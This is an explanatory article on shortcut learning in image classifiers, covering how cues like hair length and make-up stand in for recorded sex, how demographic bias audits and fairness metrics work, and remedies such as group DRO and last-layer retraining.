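# Shortcut learning in vision models and why demographic bias audits miss it

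## What a shortcut is and what a bias audit measures

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. Developers build one by giving a neural network many pictures with the correct labels and adjusting the network until its answers mostly match. Suppose the pictures are faces and the labels are "male" and "female". In most photographs the women have longer hair than the men, so a network can score well by relying largely on hair length. Such a classifier labels most people correctly but mislabels many women with short hair. This example is simplified, but Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, noticed that an IBM classifier's errors on darker-skinned women fell mostly on those with short hair. Other classifiers, however, still did worse on darker-skinned women when the researchers cropped out the hair.

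The literature calls this task gender classification. "Recorded sex" is a more exact term, because the model predicts the dataset's male or female label, which is often someone's guess from a photograph. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) concede that "sex" would be more accurate than "gender" under the standard definitions, and they keep "gender" only because earlier studies used it.

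A bias audit compares a model's results between demographic groups, such as women and men. If most women in the test photographs have long hair, the hair-length classifier can perform nearly as well on women as on men, even though most of its errors are on short-haired women.

### Shortcuts, cues and proxies

Going by hair length is an example of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In the paper's account, most possible rules for turning a picture into an answer are useless. Some work on the training pictures, and some of those also work on new pictures from the same source, which developers usually use to test a model. A shortcut passes this test but, unlike the intended rule, stops working when the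 data change in some systematic way.

In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were put elsewhere it dropped to random guessing, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on pictures with the same arrangement can distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training data shows that shape is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". This matters more for faces than for stars, because people also use hairstyles to judge sex, as Muthukumar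 and colleagues point out.

A cue is a visible feature that a model can use, such as hair length, make-up, glasses or the background. A cue becomes a proxy when the model uses it in place of the property the model is meant to predict. For example, a network trained on cows in pastures may label an image "cow" because of the grass, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The correlation between cows and grass exists in the photographs, but researchers call it spurious because grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Conflicting cases are images that reverse the usual correlation, such as cows on beaches or women with short hair. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "shortcut" to the cue itself, but it is clearer to keep the term for the rule.

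In this literature, Y is the task label, which the model is trained to predict, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's prediction. A is the sensitive attribute, a demographic property such as recorded sex, ethnicity or age.

### Two directions of substitution

Demographic shortcuts run in two opposite directions, and it is easy to confuse them because both can involve the same photographs.

One kind of shortcut occurs when a model trained to predict sex or ethnicity relies on appearance cues such as hair length, make-up or glasses. The model fails on people who do not look the way their group usually looks in the training data.

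Conversely, a model can use signs of sex or ethnicity to predict a label that has nothing to do with either. Achara and colleagues study three tasks of this kind, each with sex as the sensitive attribute: hair colour in celebrity photographs, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. If nearly all the blond people in the training photographs are women, a model can treat a female face as evidence of blond hair, and it will tend to miss blond men. People may not be able to see the signs a model uses. For example, networks can classify sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably by eye.

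Withholding the sensitive attribute from the model does not prevent this. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls that approach "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it because other features usually carry the same information. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Amazon's hiring tool, which favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, since the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. The problem is worse with images, because developers rarely supply sex as a separate input and the pixels contain plenty of signs of it.

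The direction affects whether an auditor has a label for the shortcut. When signs of sex stand in for hair colour, the auditor has a label for sex and can compare blond men with blond women. These are two label-attribute groups, each combining one value of Y with one value of A. When hair length stands in for sex, an auditor who sorts people by sex and ethnicity has no label for hair length.

### The usual audit and its formulas

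An audit of a classifier normally goes as follows:

1. Collect test images for which the task label is known.
2. Assign each image to a demographic group.
3. Run the model and compute its accuracy, or its error rates, within each group.
4. Compare the groups.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris et al., 2025) calls this procedure "disaggregated evaluation", in which people treat a difference between groups as evidence of unfairness. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed et al., 2026) says that current fairness evaluations in computer vision still focus mainly on comparing results by gender, race, ethnicity and age.

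The first two steps often use one of three public face datasets. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph is labelled with 40 true-or-false attributes, such as grey hair or wearing a hat. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, roughly balanced across seven race groups. UTKFace has about 20,000 faces from the web, labelled by age, sex and race, with ages ranging from newborn to 116.

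The labels in all three datasets are judgements about how somebody looks. A labelling company annotated CelebA, and *Fairness GAN* (2018) describes the annotators as 50 paid participants aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, who also had to mark each face as attractive or not. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) documents errors in these labels. For FairFace, three crowd workers judged each image and the researchers kept the majority answer. They then trained a model on those answers and rechecked the images where it disagreed. For UTKFace, an algorithm estimated age, sex and race and one person checked the estimates, according to AICIP, the group behind the dataset's web page. Relying on such judgements limits what an audit can find, because if an annotator took a short-haired woman for a man, a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

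For the comparison itself, the simplest measure is the accuracy gap, the difference between the best and the worst group:

accuracy gap = max over a of P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) − min over a of P(Ŷ = Y | A = a)

*Example: a model that is right about 97% of men and 91% of women has a gap of 6 percentage points.*

P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) is the probability that the answer is right for a person in group a. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) describes subtracting the lowest group's value from the highest as a common way to compare groups, for error rates as well as accuracy. Kärkkäinen and Joo instead take the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' accuracies and report the largest value over all pairs.

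Demographic parity leaves accuracy out. It requires the model to give the positive answer equally often in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for all groups a and b

*Example: a hair-colour model answers "blond" for 20% of the women and 20% of the men.*

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) relates demographic parity to the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which the selection rate for any group must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Hardt and colleagues object that a model can satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another, provided the percentages match. They also object that the condition rules out a perfect model if Y really is more common in one group. For example, if recorded sex is both Y and A, a perfect classifier answers "female" for every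 woman and no man, which is the greatest possible violation of demographic parity.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds as a remedy. The model must give the positive answer equally often in every group among people who have the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1

*Example: the model answers "blond" for 90% of blond women and 90% of blond men, and for 5% of dark-haired women and 5% of dark-haired men.*

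A perfect model always satisfies this condition, but the condition does not fit every audit. Kärkkäinen and Joo use it to compare races in gender classification. They use plain accuracy to compare women with men, because Y and A are then both gender.

An audit's result can depend on the measure it uses. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applies a range of common measures to face recognition and finds that they disagree enough to cast doubt on reports that use only one. A gap between groups also doesn't prove that a model is flawed. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups when the groups differ. For example, if one group has more borderline cases of a disease, any model will make more mistakes in that group, even without a shortcut.

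Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their own criterion that is more serious for the study of shortcuts. They call a test "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ, which is how often each combination of true label, group and answer occurs. The three formulas above are all oblivious. If each variable has two values, there are eight combinations, so the test uses only eight numbers. Two classifiers with the same eight numbers get the same result, even if one relies on hair length and the other on face shape. Hardt and colleagues also prove that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that differ in how the features, label and group depend on one another, though people might well judge those situations differently. They accept this limitation because outsiders often cannot obtain the model or its training data, and because going further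 requires assumptions about what particular features mean.

Kärkkäinen and Joo report that, on photographs from new sources, their FairFace-trained model's accuracy differed by less than 1% between men and women, and between white and non-white people. This is good evidence that the model is similarly accurate for these groups, but it doesn't show which cues the model used.

### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), and later work on faces usually starts from it. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so the researchers assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa,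 Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

Three annotators labelled each portrait for sex and skin type. The sex label was based on the person's name, title and appearance, and a dermatologist assigned the final skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", and combined these with sex to get four groups. The table gives the share of each group that the classifiers got wrong.

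| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by both sex and skin tone made the disparity stark. Microsoft's classifier was wrong about 10.7% of women overall, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women and 1.7% of lighter-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for more than 60% of each classifier's errors. Krishnan and colleagues later tested five openly available networks on FairFace, splitting the results by sex and seven race groups, and again found the lowest accuracy for Black women, about 75% on average.

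*Gender Shades* measured how often three products erred on four groups of people. It did not test why they erred, and the vendors disclosed neither their training data nor much about their methods. Buolamwini and Gebru did check one possible explanation, that the African portraits were worse photographs. The South African portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included both lighter and darker members. Every classifier still did worst on darker women within that subset, so picture quality could not fully account for the gap.

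In Gender Shades (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin might not be the only reason gender classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned faces, since it could be correlated with facial geometry or with "gender display norms" that were scarce in the training data. The same year, Muthukumar and colleagues listed hairstyle, facial structure, cosmetics and clothing as other possible causes.

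## How training leads a model to rely on a correlated cue

A classifier can detect both hairstyle and facial structure in a photograph. An invented example with only these two cues shows why training can lead it to rely more on hairstyle.

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose that half the people in a training set are women and half are men. Hair length matches recorded sex for 95% of them, meaning that the women have long hair and the men short hair. The model can also read facial structure, and its reading matches recorded sex for 85%. Assume that the two cues are independent given sex, so that the model misreads the faces of short-haired women no more often than those of long-haired women. Out of 10,000 people, the combinations are:

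| Hair length | Face reading | People | Rule that goes by hair | Rule that goes by face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches sex | Matches sex | 8,075 | Right | Right |
| Matches sex | Misleading | 1,425 | Right | Wrong |
| Misleading | Matches sex | 425 | Wrong | Right |
| Misleading | Misleading | 75 | Wrong | Wrong |

The two cues indicate different labels for 1,850 people, and hair indicates the correct one for 1,425 of them (77%). A model trained to minimize errors should therefore rely on hair whenever the cues conflict.

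Bayes' rule gives the same answer in the form of weights. Write h = +1 for long hair and −1 for short hair, and f = +1 if the face reads as female and −1 if it reads as male. Because the cues are independent given sex, and the sexes are equally common, the log-odds of "female" are a sum of two terms:

ln [P(female | h, f) / P(male | h, f)] = h × ln(0.95 / 0.05) + f × ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 2.94h + 1.73f

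*Example: a short-haired woman whose face the model reads correctly scores −2.94 + 1.73 = −1.21, so the model answers "male" and puts the probability of that at 77%.*

Since 2.94 is larger than 1.73, hair alone determines the model's answer. The face only changes the model's confidence, which is 99% when the cues agree and 77% when they don't. This rule is right for 95% of people overall but wrong for all 500 whose hair goes against the pattern, even though the face cue is correct for 425 of them. Using the face alone would be right for 85% of the 500 and 85% of everyone else, but would make 1,000 more mistakes in total.

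*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a general version of this result. With unlimited data and any number of cues that are independent given the label, logistic regression weights each cue by its log-odds. If the model reads the intended feature correctly, it gets every combination of misleading shortcuts right only if that feature outweighs all the shortcuts combined. Two cues that are each right 80% of the time weigh 1.39 each, or 2.77 together, which is enough to outweigh the face in the example. A set of shortcuts can therefore outweigh the intended feature even if each shortcut is less accurate than that feature.

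The example treats the cues as independent, but real cues rarely are. Women with long hair may also be more likely to wear make-up, and adding the weights would then count some of the evidence twice. Hair length and facial evidence also vary in degree, so a very distinctive face could outweigh slightly short hair, and accuracy on conflicting cases would be low but not zero. Training might also improve the model's accuracy from faces, which the example fixes at 85%, and above 95% the best rule would switch to the face. Finally, the example assumes that training finds the best rule, but real networks learn from limited data, pick up some cues sooner than others, and can memorise individual images.

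### Rare cases in the average loss

Standard training adjusts a network to minimise its average loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. A group of images therefore influences the result roughly in proportion to its size. Hair colour in CelebA became the usual illustration after *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reported training a network to tell blond from dark hair on 162,770 of the dataset's photographs. Only 1,387 of these show blond men. Getting all of them wrong would lower the network's average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

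On new photographs, the network was right 94.8% of the time on average but only 41.1% of the time for blond men, its worst group. Comparing men with women would mostly hide this gap, because dark-haired men outnumber blond men about forty to one. On the training photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 99.9%. The network had fitted the blond men it was trained on, so the small weight that average loss gives a rare group doesn't fully explain why it failed on new ones.

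### Easy cues come first

In the two-cue example, relying on hair gives the best average accuracy. But networks can also come to rely on an easy cue that is less accurate than the alternatives, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. The main study, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), defines a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. A single threshold is enough for the simplest cue. For a harder one, the two classes might alternate in seven bands along a line.

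In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on data with a simple cue that could predict the label at most 95% of the time and many harder, seven-band cues that each predicted it perfectly. The networks reached only about 95% accuracy, although the same networks learned the harder cues and reached 100% when the simple cue was absent. Shuffling the simple cue between examples reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance, while shuffling all the harder cues had no effect.

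In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four widely used networks trained on these pictures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that the spurious cues in real photographs are simple. Their definition of simplicity is hard to apply to faces, so it can't settle whether hair length is simpler than facial structure. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that how easily a network learns a cue depends on the network's architecture and training data as well as on the cue itself.

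Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a network relies on an easy cue instead of a harder one. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) assumes that networks learn simple features quickly, in their early layers, and that these features then keep later layers from learning complex ones. According to *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022), a network copies simple features many times internally, so the final layer gives them too much weight.

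The amount of training data also affects which cue a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the number of errors it leaves to correct. A complicated rule is favored only when there are enough examples for the errors it avoids to outweigh its longer description. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the data grew, as this theory predicts. But complex features can also be unreliable, and in some cases training on less data kept a network from learning them. More data also wouldn't help in the two-cue example, where hair is the more accurate cue.

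### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can memorise nearly any training image, so it can use a shortcut for most images, memorise exceptions such as the blond men in CelebA, and still make no training errors.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested how a network's size affects its reliance on a correlated cue. ("Overparameterised" networks are larger than necessary to fit every training example.) They trained networks of different widths on the CelebA hair-colour task, this time giving each of the four label-attribute groups equal total weight in the loss. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new images in its worst group. The widest networks made no training errors and had a lower average error on new images, but misclassified more than 60% of those in their worst group.

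The researchers' explanation is that training favours rules that leave few examples to memorise. In the two-cue example, a rule based on hair leaves 500 exceptions out of 10,000, while a rule based on the face leaves 1,500. A network that memorises as little as possible will therefore use hair. They prove that, in a simplified linear setting where almost all examples follow the pattern and the shortcut is much less noisy than the intended feature, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the group it does worst on. A small model can keep that error below a quarter.

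This also explains why giving rare groups more weight didn't fix the large networks' errors on those groups. Once the linear model fits every training example, these weights no longer affect which rule it learns. Discarding images does affect the rule, because it leaves fewer typical cases that the intended feature would misclassify. The researchers cut every CelebA group down to the size of the smallest, which left only 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on these images misclassified 15.1% of its worst group and 11.1% of images on average.

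More recent studies have looked for the memorised exceptions inside the network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird. Switching off at most three of the network's channels changed its training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on the mismatched groups, but by at most 2.2 points on the matched groups. Accuracy on new mismatched images stayed fairly stable, as expected if those channels mainly store particular training images. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that switching off such neurons improved worst-group accuracy on new images in about 75% of cases. However, the network that You and colleagues examined was far from having memorised all the exceptions, since it correctly classified only 48% and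 70% of the training images in the two mismatched groups.

### Training for the worst group

The 2019 CelebA study also tested a remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss on the training images in group g)

*Example: if the average loss is 0.9 for blond men and 0.1 for each of the other three groups, the quantity to reduce is 0.9.*

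Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and g runs over the label-attribute groups. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it takes a training example and raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that depends on the loss. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and adjusts the network in proportion to the group's new weight.

Group DRO achieved nothing on CelebA on its own, because a network that fits every training image already has almost no loss left to reduce in any group. It worked only when Sagawa and colleagues also used strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They either put a heavy penalty on large weights or stopped training early.

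| Training on CelebA hair colour | Average accuracy, new images | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, usual settings | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard, heavy penalty | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, heavy penalty | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Standard, stopped early | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
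| Group DRO, stopped early | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Adding only regularisation to standard training lowered accuracy on blond men. When a network can't fit every training example, minimising the average loss reduces accuracy on the rare group first. Group DRO more than doubled worst-group accuracy, and its average accuracy was only 1.3 to 3 points below the ordinary model's.

These results are seven years old, but the pattern persists on this benchmark. In Alavi's 2026 experiments, standard training reached 44.8% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, and group DRO reached 87.6%. Both studies used a ResNet-50 network, so their agreement is weak evidence about newer designs.

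Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but people may prefer not to disclose their sex or race, as Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*. When hair length stands in for sex, the developer would also have to suspect hair length and label the images for it. The method also assumes that the training images in each group are typical of that group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, found that existing methods, including group DRO, consistently failed when the new images in a small group differed from its training images.

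### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract, much like the score in the two-cue example. If a shortcut comes from bad weights in that sum, the rest of the network may not need retraining. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this as follows:

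1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest unchanged.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The result is close to that of group DRO, but the method requires group labels only for the small balanced set. The result also suggests that the network had learned to recognise blond hair on men but gave that information too little weight.

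An experiment with Waterbirds supports this interpretation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, almost as high as that of a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the harder cue completely. But they looked only at the networks' outputs, and in their image experiments the easy cue was always right. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with digits above photographs and tried to read the harder cue, what the photograph showed, from the networks' internal features. If the digit was misleading in even 1% of training images, they could recover the harder cue almost as accurately as a network trained on it alone. They couldn't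 do so reliably when the digit was always right and the photographs showed cars and trucks, so in that case the network may never have learned the harder cue well.

Pretraining probably explains part of the success of last-layer retraining on CelebA and Waterbirds. Those networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and may have learned useful features there. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, each of which indicated the correct animal 95% of the time. Retraining only the last layer, on images edited to break the shortcuts, brought worst-group accuracy to 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also found, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, that a retrained model can do better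 on its worst group and still be susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these experiments involve one known shortcut, but a photograph of a face can contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset with two. Each image shows a city or country type of car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses when only one of them doesn't match.

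| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels only | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Last-layer retraining, object labels only | 19.1 | 8.6 |

When given labels for one shortcut, both methods reduced the damage from that shortcut but increased the damage from the other. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut makes a model rely more on the others.

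Adding make-up to the two-cue example shows another way to get the same pattern. Suppose make-up matches recorded sex 80% of the time, which gives it a weight of 1.39. A short-haired woman who wears make-up, and whose face the model reads correctly, scores −2.94 + 1.39 + 1.73 = +0.18, so the model classifies her as female. If the developers edit the training images so that make-up no longer predicts sex, its weight drops to zero, her score falls to −1.21 and the model misclassifies her. The weight on hair hasn't changed, but make-up no longer offsets her misleading hair.

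Alavi proves that, in this kind of model, such reversals happen exactly when the suppressed cue was helping a group and its weight was at least as large as the group's winning margin. Worst-group accuracy never falls, because the worst group is the one for which every shortcut is misleading. An experiment on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, agreed with the theory. Suppressing the background lowered accuracy on birds for which only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%, and suppressing the watermark lowered accuracy on birds for which only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Suppressing both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. Neither study tested sex classification, but the same arithmetic would apply if a developer suppressed hair length as a cue and overlooked make-up.

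Developers who don't know the shortcuts in advance sometimes try to infer them from a partly trained model, assuming that it learns shortcuts first. When there are several shortcuts, the ones they infer depend on how long the model has trained. After one pass through the car images, the predictions of Li and colleagues' model agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the second object 60.6% of the time. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. Methods that used the model from the first pass reduced dependence on the background but did worse when the object was misleading, and those that used the model from the second pass had the opposite problem.

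## Hair, make-up and accessories as stand-ins for sex and ethnicity

In 2018, Muthukumar and colleagues tried to explain why commercial gender classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women. Their study is now mostly of historical interest because it tested an IBM service as it stood that August, but it did examine skin tone, hair and make-up together. Its results do not fully support its conclusion that hair is unimportant.

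The researchers could not use the Gender Shades benchmark directly because of its terms of use, so they collected 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from the same six countries and labelled each one as dark-skinned or light-skinned themselves. The IBM service gave each portrait a score between 0 and 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as "male". It correctly classified 82.5% of dark-skinned women, 98.5% of light-skinned women and more than 99% of the men in both groups.

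### Skin tone

In these portraits, light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness rather than hue, so changing brightness alone was enough to lighten or darken a person's skin. One method added or subtracted a fixed amount of brightness. The other, optimal transport, gave the picture a new distribution of brightness values while changing it as little as possible, and its results looked more realistic.

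When Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the skin of the 212 dark-skinned women, 86.6% of the scores changed by no more than 0.1 with the first method and 76.6% with the second. The service classified 5 of these women correctly only after lightening with the first method, and 9 only after lightening with the second. Darkening the skin of the 296 light-skinned women caused no new errors with the first method and two with the second. The researchers concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect.

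That is a fair description of most of the portraits, but an accuracy of 82.5% implies about 37 misclassified dark-skinned women, and the more realistic lightening corrected nine of them, about a quarter. It also moved the average score slightly towards "female", by between 0.003 and 0.071. Skin tone probably had a small effect on this service, though far too small to explain the gap.

### Hair length

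To follow up the short hair of most misclassified dark-skinned women, the researchers labelled the hair length of every woman in the set. (All the men had short hair.)

| | Correct, short hair | Correct, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Light-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

They also reported that 29 of 33 misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 72% of all the dark-skinned women had short hair, so about 24 of the 33 would be expected to have it even if hair made no difference. The count is also slightly unreliable, since the accuracy figures in the paper imply between 37 and 43 errors rather than 33. The table is better evidence because it shows that the service did worse on short-haired women in both groups.

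The same table suggests that hair length explains only part of the gap between the groups. Suppose the dark-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women, and the service's accuracy for each combination stayed the same:

actual mix: 0.72 × 75% + 0.28 × 92% = 79.8%

light-skinned women's mix: 0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% = 84.2%

The same calculation gives 95.1% for light-skinned women, so equalising hair length would shrink the gap from about 15 points to about 11. This estimate is rough because "short" can mean a bob or a shaved head, and the two groups may differ within each category. Short-haired women may also be older or wear less make-up than long-haired women, in which case some of the apparent effect of hair would be due to age or make-up.

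### Faces without hair

If hair caused the errors in IBM's service, a classifier given images without hair might be equally accurate for the two groups of women. The service could not be restricted to part of a picture, so Muthukumar and colleagues built two other classifiers and gave them only tightly cropped faces. One used facial features extracted by another IBM service. The other used features from a ResNet-50 network, and they ran it with two settings. They trained the final stage of both classifiers on CelebA photographs.

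| Cropped-face classifier | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM features | 66.3% | 80.6% | 91.5% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 features, first setting | 82.5% | 97.6% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 features, second setting | 75.4% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |

The gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned women remained, at 14 to 20 points. The researchers inferred that information about hair is unimportant, but these were different models from the one that had done worse on short-haired women. A model without access to hair has to use the face, and it may classify some groups less accurately that way. The experiment shows that a gap can arise without hair, but it doesn't show that IBM's original service, which had access to both, ignored hair.

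A direct test would change a person's hairstyle and run the same service again. Muthukumar and colleagues decided against this because they knew of no convincing way to change only the hair. Later researchers have generated faces for this purpose. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) documents that hair often hides part of the face, so even with generated faces, a new hairstyle can also change how much of the face is visible.

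Krishnan and colleagues found the same gap with cropped faces, even in networks trained on the racially balanced FairFace dataset. When they trained on UTKFace instead, where 59% of the training faces were male, average accuracy for Black women fell to 60.6%. To look for a cause, they marked 68 points on each of 7,000 faces and had an algorithm sort the faces into two clusters. About 92% of the Black faces fell into one cluster and 62.8% of the other faces into the second. When they clustered only Black faces, most of the women and most of the men fell into the same cluster. They suggest that Black women's facial structure is closer to Black men's, which makes the task harder.

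This is a hypothesis about faces. Nobody tested whether changing the shape of a face changed a classifier's answer. The positions of such points also depend on how a person holds their head.

The gap persists in newer commercial systems. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) tested several on cropped photographs of cricketers. Amazon's service correctly classified 95.4% of women from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, but 82.1% of women from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies. For Face++, the figures were 89.7% and 61.3%. The audit does not separate hair, make-up and facial structure as causes.

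### Make-up

Muthukumar and colleagues then asked which parts of a face are enough for a classifier to reach its answer. This required access to a model's internals, so they trained a small network of their own on CelebA. For each portrait, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of visible features that would still produce the same answer. For women these were mostly the lips (in pink or red), eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suspected that make-up explained this, because the celebrities in CelebA wear more of it than most people do. But lips and eyes also differ in shape between women and men, so these results don't show whether the network responds to shape or to make-up.

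John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, found the same ambiguity and investigated it. They covered one small patch of a face at a time, recorded how much a CelebA-trained network's confidence dropped, and averaged the results over many faces. They expected the jaw, cheeks and mouth to matter most for sex, but the corners of the eyes did. To check whether eye make-up was the reason, they collected a few pictures of people with and without it. Men in make-up always got a lower "male" score, and women without make-up got a somewhat lower "female" score. Some predictions flipped, especially for East Asian men. They give no numbers, and with so few pictures the result is only suggestive.

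In *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms*, Chen, Dantcheva and Ross (2014) ran three classifiers on images of the same people before and after make-up. They took the images, of 30 men and 32 women, from YouTube tutorials on using make-up to look like the other sex, and cropped out the hair and clothes.

| Classifier | Men classified as male, before and after | Women classified as female, before and after |
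|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 68.3%, then 6.7% | 100%, then 39.1% |
| AdaBoost | 78.3%, then 30.0% | 53.1%, then 9.4% |
| OpenBR | 55.0%, then 15.0% | 71.9%, then 46.9% |

These effects are large, and facial structure can't explain them because each person was compared with and without make-up. However, the make-up was designed to change a person's apparent sex. The men covered their beard shadow, and the women drew on moustaches and beards and used shading to change how their noses looked. Ordinary lipstick or mascara would presumably have a much smaller effect. The classifiers also predate most of the deep networks in use today, and the commercial one misclassified almost a third of the men before they put on any make-up.

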